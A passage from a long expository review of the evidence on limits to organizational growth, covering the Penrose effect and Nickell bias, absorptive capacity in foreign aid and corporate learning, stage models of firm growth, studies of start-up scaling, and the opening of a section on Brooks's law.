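|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 | −0.440 | −0.24 |
| Smaller half (under 11 employees) | 2.8 | −0.498 | −0.35 |
| Larger half | 5.8 | −0.299 | −0.17 |
| Younger half | 2.8 | −0.539 | −0.36 |
| Older half | 4.8 | −0.434 | −0.21 |

The published estimates for small and large firms differ by 0.20, but the difference in bias alone would be about 0.18. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that fast growth strains small firms more than large ones. The Swedish study had about nine observations per firm, so bias probably also explains part of the contrast between Sweden and the Netherlands.

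The regression also controls for the firm's size in the previous year, which complicates the correction. Chudik, Pesaran and Yang (2016), in *Half-Panel Jackknife Fixed Effects Estimation of Panels with Weakly Exogenous Regressors*, show that a similar bias arises when past results can influence a control, as past growth influences size. The effect in this regression depends on whether "size last year" means the number of employees in January or in December. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues had both figures but do not say in the article which one they used.

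The headline result could be nearly all bias or mostly real, depending on whether size means the January or the December figure. If every firm's growth were pure chance, and firms had the same mix of short and long records as in the Dutch data, the regression using the January figure would give about −0.39 for past growth and −0.41 for size, close to the published −0.44 and −0.42. Using the December figure, it would give almost zero for past growth, and most of the −0.44 would need some other explanation.

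The article never mentions Nickell bias. Its robustness checks change the sample, the controls and the adjustment for firms that closed, but keep the fixed-effects method. Corrections for the bias have existed for decades, and the usual ones look at changes from one year to the next and use older data to stand in for last year's growth. *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models* warns that a popular version works badly when each year's value is almost the same as the last, which is often true of a firm's size but not of its growth rate.

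Lockett and colleagues used a correction of this kind in their 2007 conference paper on Swedish firms that had grown over the whole decade. Their estimate of ρ was −0.634 with a standard error of 0.420, so the data were consistent with anything from about −1.5 to +0.2. The estimate was statistically significant only when they limited the sample to years in which a firm grew, which selects cases by the outcome they were trying to explain. Growth two and three years earlier had almost the same estimated effect as growth in the previous year. If the cause were the time it takes to train newcomers, the effect should fade as they learn.

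### Other reasons for a slowdown

Even an unbiased negative estimate would not show that managers were the cause. A firm might take on ten temporary workers for a one-off contract and let them go when it ends. Its growth would rise one year and fall the next, even if no manager was overstretched. Errors in the employment records can produce the same pattern, because a count that is too high makes growth look fast that year and slow the year after.

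Firms also use up their easiest opportunities first. Lockett and colleagues gave this as much weight as the shortage of managers. They argued that firms fall into routines and look for new business close to what they already do, and they thought adjustment costs alone could not explain the slowdown. If they are right, an expanding firm needs new ideas more than time to train people.

Both studies included surviving firms only if they had at least 20 employees in the final year, which adds another distortion. A firm that began with ten had to at least double in size to be included, so if it grew slowly at first, it must have grown quickly later. This creates a link between slow and fast years that has nothing to do with management.

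One detail of the Dutch results counts directly against Penrose's explanation. If integrating newcomers gets harder the more of them there are, the slowdown should be most severe after very fast growth. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues tested for a curve and found a slight one in the opposite direction. Their estimate also covers firms that shrank and implies that those firms grew faster the next year, which can be explained by an ordinary return to the average but not by a shortage of experienced managers.

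The economist Paul Geroski, who studied company growth rates, found that they are close to random, so last year's growth is a poor predictor of this year's. He concluded in 2005 that the adjustment costs of expanding cannot be very high, since they have so little visible effect on growth rates.

Geroski's finding is a useful warning not to treat the Penrose effect as a law, but his conclusion goes too far. When faster growth costs more per hire, firms have a reason to spread an expansion over several years, so one year of growth should tend to lead to another. The Penrose effect pushes the other way, toward slower growth after a fast year, and a mixture of the two could look random. Most firms also grow far more slowly than the limit allows. Average organic growth in the Dutch data was about 1 percent a year, while the limit in the example above was 50 percent. Growth figures for ordinary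 firms can therefore show that the limit rarely matters to them, but not that it doesn't exist.

### Tests that look at managers

A better test compares firms that need different amounts of management, or have different amounts to spare. Tan and Mahoney describe two studies from the 1990s, by R. S. Thompson and Scott Shane, of American firms that used franchising. A franchisee runs an outlet as an independent business, so the parent firm needs fewer managers of its own. As Penrose's theory predicts, firms that franchised grew faster than those that opened and ran their own outlets. But franchisees usually bring money as well as management, so a shortage of capital could also explain the result.

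Tan and Mahoney studied 118 investments in American industries by 92 Japanese manufacturers. Employment grew by an average of 186 percent over the first three years and 47 percent over the next three. If the Penrose effect were general, the operations that grew fastest at first should have slowed down most. On average they didn't, and operations that grew faster early tended to grow slightly faster later too.

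The result depended on how many experienced people the parent company sent from Japan. They knew the company and could train local recruits, and they made up about 10 percent of the average investment's initial staff. According to the regression, an extra 100 percentage points of early growth would have been followed by about 3 points less growth later if the parent had sent nobody, and by about 10 points more if the people it sent had made up 20 percent of the staff. Companies that had been in business longer at home also found it easier to keep growing, perhaps because they had better routines to pass on. Experience in other foreign countries made no clear difference, and an unpredictable market made continued growth less likely.

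This comes much closer to Penrose's mechanism than a comparison of one year's growth with the next. But companies may have sent more people to the places where they already planned to expand, in which case the plans explain the growth. The evidence is also thin. The study lost nearly two-thirds of its original 324 investments to missing data. Its tests were one-tailed, which makes statistical significance easier to reach, but the result for staff from Japan still fell short of the usual 5 percent level once the regression included all four conditions.

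In an earlier analysis, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, Tan and Mahoney (2005) found that fast growth slowed later growth for Japanese firms in American industries with a lot of tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, and in industries that were highly global or heavily unionized. The result for tacit knowledge fits Penrose's argument best. If newcomers can't learn a job from a manual, each needs more of an experienced person's time, which raises t in the model. If t rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a group that could have grown by 50 percent a year can grow by only 25 percent.

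## Absorptive capacity for money and for knowledge, 1961 onward

While Penrose was writing about firms, economists who studied poor countries were arguing about a similar limit. They used "absorptive capacity" to mean how much capital a country could put to good use if it was short of engineers, managers and administrators. Around 1990, two management researchers used the same phrase to mean a firm's ability to learn from outsiders.

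### How much capital a country can use

In *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries* (1961), the MIT economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan used absorptive capacity, which he described as the ability to use capital productively, to work out how much aid poor countries required. Single projects could lose money, but a country's investment as a whole had to cover its costs and yield a reasonable rise in income. He thought many countries could raise investment by 20 to 30 percent within a few years. Going much faster would be hard, because foreign experts could assist local administrators but not replace them.

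He suggested three ways to estimate a country's capacity: measuring how fast its investment had grown over the past five years or more, checking whether it saved a larger share of new income than of existing income, and judging how well organized it was. He didn't think such a judgment was very arbitrary, since businessmen, economists "or even average tourists" would mostly agree on which countries had more potential.

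By 1965 the term was common in debates about aid, and people were drawing opposite conclusions from it. Some held that poor countries could absorb far more than donors were offering. Others took the shortage of good projects as proof that there was already too much money. John Adler, who ran the World Bank's Economic Development Institute, defined the term in *Absorptive Capacity* (1965) as the amount of investment "that can be made at an acceptable rate of return" while the supply of co-operant factors, the things capital needs alongside it, such as skilled workers and competent managers, stays the same.

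Under this definition, a country's capacity depends on the return that investors or donors will accept. The table shows this for two invented countries that carry out their best projects first. Each percentage is the return on the last $10 million invested.

| Invested in one year | Poor country | Same country with more engineers and managers | Rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 24% | 24% | 14% |
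| $20 million | 18% | 21% | 13% |
| $30 million | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| $40 million | 6% | 15% | 11% |
| $50 million | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| $60 million | −6% | 9% | 9% |

If a donor requires a return of at least 12 percent, the poor country can absorb $30 million. If the donor accepts 6 percent, the country can absorb $40 million. The rich country can also absorb $30 million at 12 percent, but it can absorb $90 million at 6 percent if its returns keep falling at the same slow rate. Adler thought this contrast was typical. Poor countries have so little capital that their first projects earn very high returns, but they soon run short of people to carry out more. He thought an absolute limit, beyond which no project in the country could earn a positive return, was unlikely.

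Average returns are as misleading here as average output per person is in a research group. The poor country earns an average of 12 percent on $50 million, which looks acceptable, but the last $10 million earned nothing. Past growth in investment is also a poor guide. Adler objected to a measure of this kind, similar to Rosenstein-Rodan's first, because the growth may only reflect a larger supply of money, and some of the investment may have been wasted.

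The third column of the table shows that once the poor country has trained more engineers and managers, it can absorb $50 million at 12 percent instead of $30 million. Adler therefore distinguished short-run capacity, which in practice means the projects that are ready to start, from what a country could absorb after three or four years or in the long run. Absorptive capacity for money is thus mainly a limit on the rate of investment. The dictionary entry *Absorptive Capacity* (Eckaus, 2018) defines it as the idea that new investment becomes less productive as the rate of investment rises, which closely resembles Uzawa's cost curve for firms.

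Adler listed five kinds of shortage that reduce returns:

- knowledge, for example of soils, rivers and suitable technology
- skills, including the skill of preparing projects
- management experience, which Adler doubted anyone could teach systematically
- institutions, where procedures are slow or law and order is weak
- social and cultural conditions, such as resistance to factory discipline

Foreign advisers could help with the first three but could do little about the others in the short run. Even where advice helped, it took time, so a country also had a limited capacity to absorb advice.

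These shortages are often local. A highway department might run out of planning engineers while the country could still use more money for irrigation. An oil company drilling in an uninhabited desert might face no practical limit if it could bring its own staff and equipment. Adler concluded that general policies to raise absorptive capacity made little sense, and that people should find out what was scarce in each case. When returns are low, the next dollar may do more good spent on training than on another road.

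### The dispute over the "big push"

Rosenstein-Rodan himself had given a reason to start with large investments, though a cautious donor would start small if returns always fell as investment rose. *Notes on the Theory of the "Big Push"* (Rosenstein-Rodan, 1957) describes a new shoe factory that would employ a hundred jobless workers. They would spend only part of their wages on shoes, so the factory might not find enough customers, and probably nobody would build it. But if ten thousand people got jobs in a hundred factories and farms that made most of what workers buy, they would be one another's customers.

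As an illustration, he put the cost of such a group of factories and farms at $20 million and the cost of the power, transport and other services they needed at $60 million to $80 million. A country that invested much less than the total of $80 million to $100 million might gain little from it. Foreign trade would reduce the minimum, because a shoe factory can export, but he didn't think it would remove the need for a large initial investment.

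Adler accepted that returns can rise when projects depend on each other. A hydroelectric dam is hard to build in small stages, and it pays well only if somebody uses a lot of the power immediately. Suppose a dam costs $50 million and earns $2 million a year, or 4 percent. Adding an aluminum smelter for $30 million raises total earnings to $9.6 million, or 12 percent of the combined $80 million. If the minimum acceptable return is 12 percent, the country can absorb $80 million for both projects but not $50 million for the dam alone. Adler's real example was the Volta project in Ghana, which also combined power with aluminum.

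He doubted that this would work for a whole economy, because people who can plan and run a hundred new factories are in short supply. Returns might therefore rise as linked projects are completed and then fall as the country runs out of managers. Whether a big push works depends on whether the projects are completed before the managers run out, which can't be determined from either theory without evidence about the particular country.

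*Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) points out that Rosenstein-Rodan contributed to both theories and that economists of his time saw no contradiction between them. Economists then used absorptive capacity to argue for more aid. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted donors to promise money for a decade or more, up to the limit of what each country could use, because he thought the promise would encourage greater effort. By the mid-2000s, when the United Nations was calling for aid to double, skeptics were using the same idea to warn about waste.

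### What aid studies found

Many later studies looked for the point at which more aid stops helping. A common method is to estimate

g = a + bA + cA²

where g is economic growth, A is aid as a percentage of GDP, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. If b is positive and c is negative, more aid goes with faster growth until A reaches −b/(2c), and with slower growth after that. If b is 0.4 and c is −0.01, for example, the turning point is 20 percent of GDP.

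Twenty percent is also the figure researchers cite most often, according to *Aid absorption* (Haider, 2018), a review for the British government. But the estimates in the review range from 8 to 45 percent. For a country with a GDP of $10 billion, that means anywhere from $0.8 billion to $4.5 billion a year, which is too wide a range to base a budget on.

Even a precise turning point would overstate absorptive capacity in Adler's sense. Adler's limit is the amount of aid at which the return drops below the acceptable minimum, while the turning point is the larger amount at which more aid adds no growth at all. In the table, the poor country reaches Adler's limit at $30 million and the turning point at $50 million.

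The estimates also do not reliably separate cause from effect. Many studies include emergency relief in total aid, so a disaster may increase the aid a country receives while also damaging its economy. Aid can also succeed without raising growth. One study that Haider cites found that household consumption responded to aid more strongly than investment did, which may be what a donor trying to relieve poverty wants.

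Some better evidence comes from World Bank projects, which the Bank's evaluators rate on a six-point scale. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney report that the success rate fell sharply as total aid rose in countries with stable export earnings, but did not clearly fall in those with unstable earnings. In countries the UN classes as least developed, projects succeeded less often on average, but their predicted success rate rose with aid until aid reached about 17 percent of GDP. Their explanation is that aid cushions these countries against shocks.

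A project's rating measures the effect of aid more directly than a country's growth rate does. But donors choose where to send aid, and they may send more to fragile countries where they expect projects to succeed. So the results are better evidence against a single threshold for all countries than for the claim that the poorest countries can absorb the most aid.

These studies mostly concern the amount of aid, although Adler's argument was largely about time. Haider describes one study of speed, which found that projects were less likely to succeed if they were undertaken while a government was rapidly increasing public investment. A rate limit predicts this, but the effect was fairly small.

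Donors also cause part of the problem. When many of them fund small projects in the same country, each with its own procedures and reports, they use up the time of the few administrators who could run the projects. Some donors hire those administrators away. Haider cites interview-based research that found ministries sometimes struggled more with donors' procedures than with public management in general. In some cases, simple training reportedly raised absorptive capacity by as much as 100 percent in two to three years. If so, paperwork probably accounted for much of the original limit.

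Donors agreed in Paris in 2005 to harmonize their procedures, but Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney found progress very slow. They proposed that donors pay according to results, such as lower child mortality, and leave the choice of policies to the recipient. Another suggestion in Haider's review is to check a plan's assumptions. For example, a police training program may assume that recruits can read. If they can't, it is easier for the donor to add literacy classes or change the plan than to change the society.

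### What a firm can learn from outsiders

Firms can read what universities publish and study what competitors sell, but many of them can't use it. In a 1989 paper, the economist Wesley Cohen and the management researcher Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's own research both produces inventions and teaches the firm enough to understand other people's. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they defined the term as the ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends.

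A simplified version of their model is

K = R + a(R) × E

where K is the new knowledge a firm gains, R is what its own research produces, and E is the useful knowledge available outside. The share of E that the firm can use, a(R), rises with its own research. Suppose there are 100 units of knowledge outside. A firm that produces 10 units itself and can use 10 percent of the rest gains 20. If it doubles its research and can then use 18 percent, it gains 38. Of the extra 18 units, 10 come from its own research and 8 from understanding more of what others have done.

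Cohen and Levinthal based the idea on studies of how individuals learn. In one, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. New facts are easier to remember and use when they connect with something familiar.

This makes absorptive capacity cumulative. What a firm learns this year makes next year's learning easier and helps it tell which new developments matter. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice when the field becomes valuable, because it needs some absorptive capacity to see that it should have more. If it does notice, catching up may cost more than it is worth by then. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout" and pointed out that a firm in this position could be behaving rationally.

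### Shared knowledge, diverse knowledge and gatekeepers

An organization can learn badly even if its employees learn quickly, because whoever understands a new result has to explain it to the colleagues who could use it. Those colleagues can follow the explanation only if they share enough background with the person giving it. But if everyone has the same background, they may all fail to recognize a useful result from another field.

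The balance can shift as people work together. Cohen and Levinthal cited a study of 50 research and development teams in which teams that had been together longer communicated less with outsiders and other project groups. Such a team can end up dismissing outside ideas as "not invented here". Cohen and Levinthal recommended that people's knowledge overlap only partly, and gave the example of Japanese firms that moved researchers into marketing or manufacturing for several years. They did not say how to find the right amount of overlap, which probably differs between kinds of work.

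Some groups rely on a gatekeeper, a person who follows outside work and translates it for the others. This saves them time and is most useful when the outside field is far from their own. They still need enough background to understand the gatekeeper's explanations. Relying on one gatekeeper is risky when a field is changing unpredictably, because nobody can tell in advance who will need which result. In that case it is better for many people to have outside contacts.

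Cohen and Levinthal also asked whether a firm could buy absorptive capacity by hiring experts. They thought it could only partly do so, for much the same reason Penrose gave about managers, and cited evidence that new technical staff took a long time to integrate. But they were concerned with how well a firm could use outside knowledge rather than how fast it could grow.

### The evidence from research budgets

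Cohen and Levinthal could not observe learning directly, so they looked at research spending. If research helps firms learn, firms should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They combined the 1975 to 1977 research budgets of 1,719 business units in 318 American firms with a survey in which research managers rated the relevance of eleven sciences on a seven-point scale.

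They assumed that firms would find basic sciences such as physics harder to use than applied sciences such as metallurgy, which are closer to their needs. The results were consistent with this assumption. In one estimate, an extra point of relevance was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.19 percent of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.08 percent of sales for an applied science.

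Cohen and Levinthal also tested the effect of spillovers, meaning valuable knowledge that leaks to competitors. Economists had usually assumed that spillovers discourage research, since rivals share the benefit. Cohen and Levinthal argued that spillovers also encourage it, because a firm has to do research to make use of the knowledge that leaks from its rivals. They had enough data to examine four industry groups separately, and in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where spillovers were greater.

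The results fit the theory, but other theories could fit them too. Industries close to basic science may simply have more worth inventing, and would spend more on research even if outside knowledge were easy to absorb. Computer science also went against the prediction, because Cohen and Levinthal classed it as applied but it looked more like a basic science. They suggested that it was moving so fast that firms had to spend more to keep up. That may well be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

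### How researchers used the term afterwards

The article became very popular, and many researchers adopted research spending as a measure of absorptive capacity. This is a weak measure because spending doesn't show how much a firm learned. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, cite a study of alliances between drug and biotechnology companies in which research spending explained relatively little about learning. Firms learned more from partners whose basic scientific knowledge was similar to their own. If so, an organization has no single absorptive capacity, because how much it can learn depends partly on whom it learns from.

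*Absorptive capacity*, a 2002 review by Shaker Zahra and Gerard George, divides a firm's absorptive capacity into two parts. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, and realized capacity is the ability to transform and exploit it. A laboratory whose staff read every new paper but never change their experiments has plenty of potential capacity and little realized capacity. A firm with the opposite problem may do well for a while by exploiting what it knows, then run out of new ideas.

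The split between potential and realized capacity was controversial, and a 2007 reply by Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin recommended going back to the separate steps of recognizing, acquiring, assimilating or transforming, and exploiting knowledge. But some evidence supports the split. Volberda and colleagues describe a study of units within one large firm, where job rotation and contact between departments were associated with higher potential capacity, and close ties among employees with higher realized capacity. Firms might therefore need different remedies depending on which capacity they lack, although a study of a single company is limited evidence for this.

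By then the larger problem was that many authors used the term without much thought. Lane, Koka and Pathak, in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity* (2006), examined 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had reified the idea, treating it as a thing whose meaning everyone already knew. Only 64 of the papers discussed it in any depth. If one study measures absorptive capacity by patents and another by research spending, their results may be largely unrelated.

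The research also neglected individuals and managers. Volberda and colleagues mapped the keywords of 1,213 publications from 1992 to 2005 and found hardly any that referred to either. Cohen and Levinthal had devoted much of their article to who knows what and who talks to whom, but most later researchers studied research budgets, alliances and patents.

### What each sense would have to measure

Measuring absorptive capacity for money requires the return on the most recent project or grant, a stated minimum return to compare it with, and a stated period. The simplest measure in use divides the money a recipient has spent by the money donors offered. It leaves out the return, so a recipient that spends everything on time scores 100 percent even if all the money is wasted.

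Measuring absorptive capacity for knowledge would require tracking particular outside results and recording whether the organization noticed, understood and used them, and how long each step took. It would also require a comparison with other organizations that had access to the same results, because otherwise an organization in a field with little to learn would look slow.

Neither sense of absorptive capacity was defined as a number of hires, although a new engineer may help a country use more capital, and a recruit from a neighboring field may help a laboratory understand work it used to ignore. AI safety organizations usually use the term to mean how many newcomers the existing staff can train and supervise, which is much closer to Penrose's question.

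## Stage models of growth and their crises, 1972 onward

In a stage model, a growing organization keeps outgrowing the way it is managed, so each style of management has its own size limit. An organization that reaches this limit has to change how it is managed before it can grow much further, whereas a firm at Penrose's limit mostly has to wait.

The management researcher Larry Greiner proposed the most influential of these models in *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow* (1972). He thought that companies typically grow steadily for four to eight years and then go through a crisis, which they survive only by changing their management practices. Companies can get into trouble by changing too late or too early. In one of his examples, a retail chain went bankrupt because its executives clung to an outdated structure that gave them power. In another, a small research company adopted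 too formal a structure too early, floundered for several years and was bought by a larger firm.

### Greiner's five phases

In the first phase, creativity, the founders put all their energy into making and selling a product. They dislike management, and people coordinate by talking to each other. Growth then brings larger production runs, a need for proper accounts, and employees who care less about the product than the early ones did. The founders end up with management duties they never wanted and start to quarrel. Greiner's solution to this leadership crisis is a strong business manager whom the founders will accept.

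The new manager begins the second phase, direction, by separating manufacturing from marketing, introducing budgets and work standards, and keeping most decisions at the top. This works until junior managers know more about their markets and machinery than their bosses. They resent having to follow procedures, and some leave. Most companies get through this autonomy crisis by delegating.

In the third phase, delegation, the managers of plants and regions run their own operations and earn bonuses for results, while headquarters reads reports and intervenes only when something goes wrong. Eventually top executives feel they have lost control. This differs from the control loss in Williamson's model because here the local managers prefer to go their own way. Executives who try to take decisions back usually fail because the company's operations have become too varied.

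Companies that get past this crisis enter the fourth phase, coordination. They group their units by product, plan formally, and hire headquarters staff to review spending. In time, local managers resent direction from people who don't know local conditions, headquarters staff complain that local managers won't cooperate, and procedures matter more than solving problems. The remedy for this red tape crisis is the fifth phase, collaboration, in which teams from several departments solve problems together and headquarters experts advise rather than direct.

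Greiner marked the crisis at the end of the fifth phase with a question mark. He guessed that intense teamwork and constant pressure for new ideas would exhaust employees, but said there was little clear evidence.

Greiner didn't specify a headcount at which any of the crises occurs. Companies in fast-growing industries reach them sooner, and an organization that stays small can keep the same practices for a long time. He thought some managers might reasonably decide not to grow.

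For evidence, Greiner cited case studies at Harvard Business School, a 1971 collection of research on organizational growth and a few journal articles. He didn't report how many companies went through the phases in order. *A terminal assessment of stages theory* (Levie and Lichtenstein, 2010) quotes him as saying years later that his sample "was small, mostly secondary data" and came largely from makers of industrial and consumer goods.

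He also hoped that readers would find the model obvious, and took this as a useful test of its validity. It is a poor test because every large company was once small, and most have argued at some point about how much headquarters should control. A manager could therefore probably recognize all five phases even in a company that had gone through them in a different order.

### Small businesses and nonprofits

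In *The Five Stages of Small Business Growth* (1983), Churchill and Lewis objected that earlier models assumed a company had to grow. Their stages were existence, survival, success, take-off and resource maturity. A firm in the first stage is looking for customers and trying to deliver what it has sold, and one in the second needs enough money to break even. At the success stage, the owner can choose whether to use what the company has achieved to expand. A profitable restaurant can stay at this stage for decades without being considered a failure.

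Susan Kenny Stevens, a consultant to nonprofits, proposed seven stages in her book *Nonprofit Lifecycles* (2001): idea, start-up, growth, maturity, decline, turnaround and terminal. She looked separately at an organization's programs, management, board, finances and administrative systems, because they can be at different stages. For example, a charity might run a mature program with a start-up's bookkeeping. This is more useful than giving the whole organization one label, but the book is a practical guide rather than a tested theory.

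### Tests of the sequence

Levie and Lichtenstein examined 104 stage models of business growth published between 1962 and 2006. Fifty of them were meant to apply to any firm, and these had three to eleven stages. The number of stages did not converge over time, and hardly any two researchers defined a stage in the same way. Greiner's article was the most common source, cited as an inspiration for 21 later models, but 44 percent of the models had no theoretical connection to any other stage model.

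Stage models could still be right despite this disagreement, because two people can divide a human life into three ages or seven and describe the same life. The tests that Levie and Lichtenstein collected are more damaging because they measure whether firms go through the stages in the predicted order.

| Firms studied | Model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 36 firms (1984) | A combination of several life-cycle models | Firms changed in sudden leaps, but in no fixed order |
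| Large samples of minicomputer, cement, airline and glass companies (1986) | Greiner's | Most successful firms transformed themselves in crises, but in no common order |
| High-potential firms (1994) | Churchill and Lewis's | Nearly 40 percent did not follow the predicted path |
| 645 small firms (1994) | A life cycle with only two stages | Stage was a poor guide to a firm's problems, and competition was a better one |
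| 93 high-technology ventures over ten years (2006) | A life cycle | Fewer than a third followed anything like the predicted path |

About 60 percent of the firms followed the path in Churchill and Lewis's model, so the result is less bad for the model than it sounds. How much that figure supports the model depends on how many firms would have followed the path by chance. But the researchers who ran the test, including Churchill himself, concluded that "stages of growth" was no longer an appropriate term.

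Robert Kazanjian and Robert Drazin reported more favorable results in several papers between 1988 and 1990. Kazanjian had designed his model for new high-technology ventures, which should have made it easier to support, but Levie and Lichtenstein consider its support only modest. It misclassified many firms, including some that had moved back to an earlier stage.

Drazin and Kazanjian also reanalyzed the data on the 36 firms and got better predictions by using fewer stages. Their conclusion depended on how they counted firms that had not changed stage. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 30 move forward a stage, 10 move back and 60 stay where they are. The model is right 90 percent of the time if the 60 count as successes, 75 percent if they are left out, and 30 percent if they count as failures. The theory includes no prediction of how long a stage should last, so there is no good way to choose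 among these figures.

Levie and Lichtenstein promoted an alternative in which firms move between distinct states in no set order. But they kept the older theory's observation that growing firms seem to run in one recognizable way for a while and then change to another, sometimes abruptly.

### Diagnosis or prediction

Stage models have remained popular with teachers and consultants. Defenders usually argue that the models help managers diagnose problems and were never meant as forecasts. A founder who has read about the leadership crisis may stop blaming a colleague for trouble that comes from the company's size. Greiner described his phases as "only approximations" and thought managers shouldn't wait for conclusive evidence before using them. In one study, all the founders could place their own company in one of five stages.

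The defense is reasonable as long as the models only name common problems, but Greiner also prescribed remedies. He wrote that a crisis "can be ended only by certain specific solutions" and warned managers against skipping phases. Telling overworked founders to hire a strong manager implies a testable prediction that this will help more than delegating or staying small. When *Harvard Business Review* republished the article in 1998, Greiner added a commentary titled "Revolution Is Still Inevitable", which also sounds like a forecast.

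### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

Researchers at Stanford followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s until 2001. They asked each firm's founder and current chief executive for their views on what would keep people at the firm, whom to hire, and how to coordinate the work. *The Road Taken*, an early report by Baron, Burton and Hannan on 100 of the firms, examined how founders' answers shaped later personnel practices.

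The most common approach, which the researchers called the engineering model, combined interesting work, hiring for immediately useful skills, and informal control by colleagues. Replacing informal control with formal procedures turned it into what they called a bureaucracy. This change resembles Greiner's move from creativity to direction, so the project partly tests whether that move helps.

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found that staff turnover at 101 of the firms averaged about 13 percent a year. Firms that had changed their employment model lost more people, especially long-serving employees, and higher turnover led to worse performance later. If turnover stays at 13 percent, 57 percent of a firm's original staff remain after four years. At 26 percent, fewer than 30 percent do. On Penrose's account, experienced staff have to train the newcomers, so a change meant to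 prepare a firm for growth could slow its growth for a while.

The direction of causation is uncertain because Baron and colleagues couldn't date the changes. A firm that was losing staff might have changed its model to try to keep them.

In a later study with better timing, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) compared the founder's model with that of the chief executive at the time of the interview, then recorded which firms failed. Of 154 firms, 28 failed. Firms that had changed their model without hiring an outside chief executive failed at about three times the rate of firms that had done neither. Because so few firms failed, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 1.2 to 9 times the rate.

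The study also bears on Greiner's cure for the leadership crisis. Firms that had hired an outside chief executive but kept their employment model failed at about 0.9 times the rate of firms that had neither hired an outsider nor changed their model. Only 18 firms were in the first group, too small a sample to show whether hiring an outsider helps or harms a firm, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about one-sixth to nearly five.

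Changing its model had no clear effect on a firm's chances of going public. But among the 42 firms that went public after the interviews, those that had changed their model without an outside chief executive grew in value about 5 percent a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues calculated that after three years an unchanged firm would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that had changed. This ratio is too high because it leaves out a term in their equation that gradually narrows gaps between firms' valuations. Including that term lowers the ratio to about 3.6, which is still surprisingly large.

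The biggest confound is earlier trouble, since a firm with a weak product might both change how it treats its staff and later go out of business. Hannan and colleagues adjusted for revenue, industry and venture capital, and found nothing else that clearly predicted a change of model, but a firm's prospects are hard to measure. Some of the changes may also reflect differences of opinion between the founder and the chief executive, who were often different people. In the turnover study, 64 percent of firms still run by a founder showed no change, compared with 24 percent of the others.

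None of this shows that the firms were wrong to change. Greiner expected companies to fail during these transitions, and the firms that stayed informal may have been the ones that could do so without harm. But if growing firms needed formal procedures, those that moved from engineering to bureaucracy should have done better than those that made other changes. Hannan and colleagues looked for particular changes that helped and found almost none, though only 12 firms made that move, so they could have detected only a large benefit from it.

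### Start-ups that hire managers early

In *When Do Startups Scale?*, Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School studied a much larger sample of 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American start-ups founded after 2010. Companies don't announce when they start to scale, so Lee and Kim used the first posting for a manager or salesperson as a marker, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup*. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that start-ups took four years on average to reach this point. Those that reached it within six to twelve months of their founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail, and no more likely to be bought or go public.

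If 10 in 100 start-ups would otherwise fail over some period, that increase means 12 to 14 would fail. The effect is much smaller than the one in the Stanford project, but it comes from a far larger sample.

Lee's explanation is that founders see some early demand, raise money and hire people to sell a product before they know whether it will keep selling. This has little to do with management capacity. Early scalers were also much less likely to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. If Lee is right, hiring a first manager is mostly a sign that the firm has committed too soon, and it would be a mistake to conclude that small organizations should avoid managers.

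Start-ups also choose when to scale, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Platform businesses, which connect buyers with sellers, tend both to scale early and to fail, so the kind of business could account for part of the link between the two. Investors may also push hardest for growth at the riskiest firms. A job posting shows only that a firm wanted to hire.

Employee reviews provide weaker evidence about fast growth, because the people who post them aren't a random sample of employees and an unhappy team can still be productive. In *Firm growth and the job satisfaction of the startup workforce*, Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025) analyzed employer reviews posted on Glassdoor by 7,962 employees of 263 start-ups. Satisfaction rose with moderate growth in headcount and fell when growth was very fast. They had predicted this pattern from Penrose's theory, but they describe the support for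 it as modest.

### The size at which informality stops working

Informal coordination very likely breaks down at some size, since nobody can keep up with hundreds of colleagues by chatting. Levie and Lichtenstein also found that the extent of formal systems was the most common feature in descriptions of stages. But no study here establishes a headcount at which informal coordination breaks down.

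The Stanford researchers sampled only firms with at least ten employees, because they assumed that an organization needs some minimum size before it needs formal systems. In the turnover study, the median firm had about 40 employees at the start of a year. In the failure study's data, 49 firms had founders who began with the engineering model, and 25 of those firms still had a chief executive who favored it at the time of the interview. Evidently, many leaders of firms with well over ten employees still planned to rely on informal control, although the interviews recorded their ideas about management rather than how their firms were run.

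Finding the threshold would require monthly headcounts, the dates when firms introduced formal procedures, their output before and after those dates, and a comparison with firms of the same size and industry that stayed informal.

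## Brooks's law and communication overhead, 1975 to AI agents

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) gave software engineers a more exact account of why informal coordination stops working. Its most famous sentence is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which Brooks named Brooks's law and admitted was an outrageous oversimplification.

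Brooks gave three reasons why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project's technology, goals, strategy and plan from the people already writing the program. Each new person is also someone else to keep informed. And some tasks can't be divided, which Brooks illustrated with pregnancy, since it takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned.

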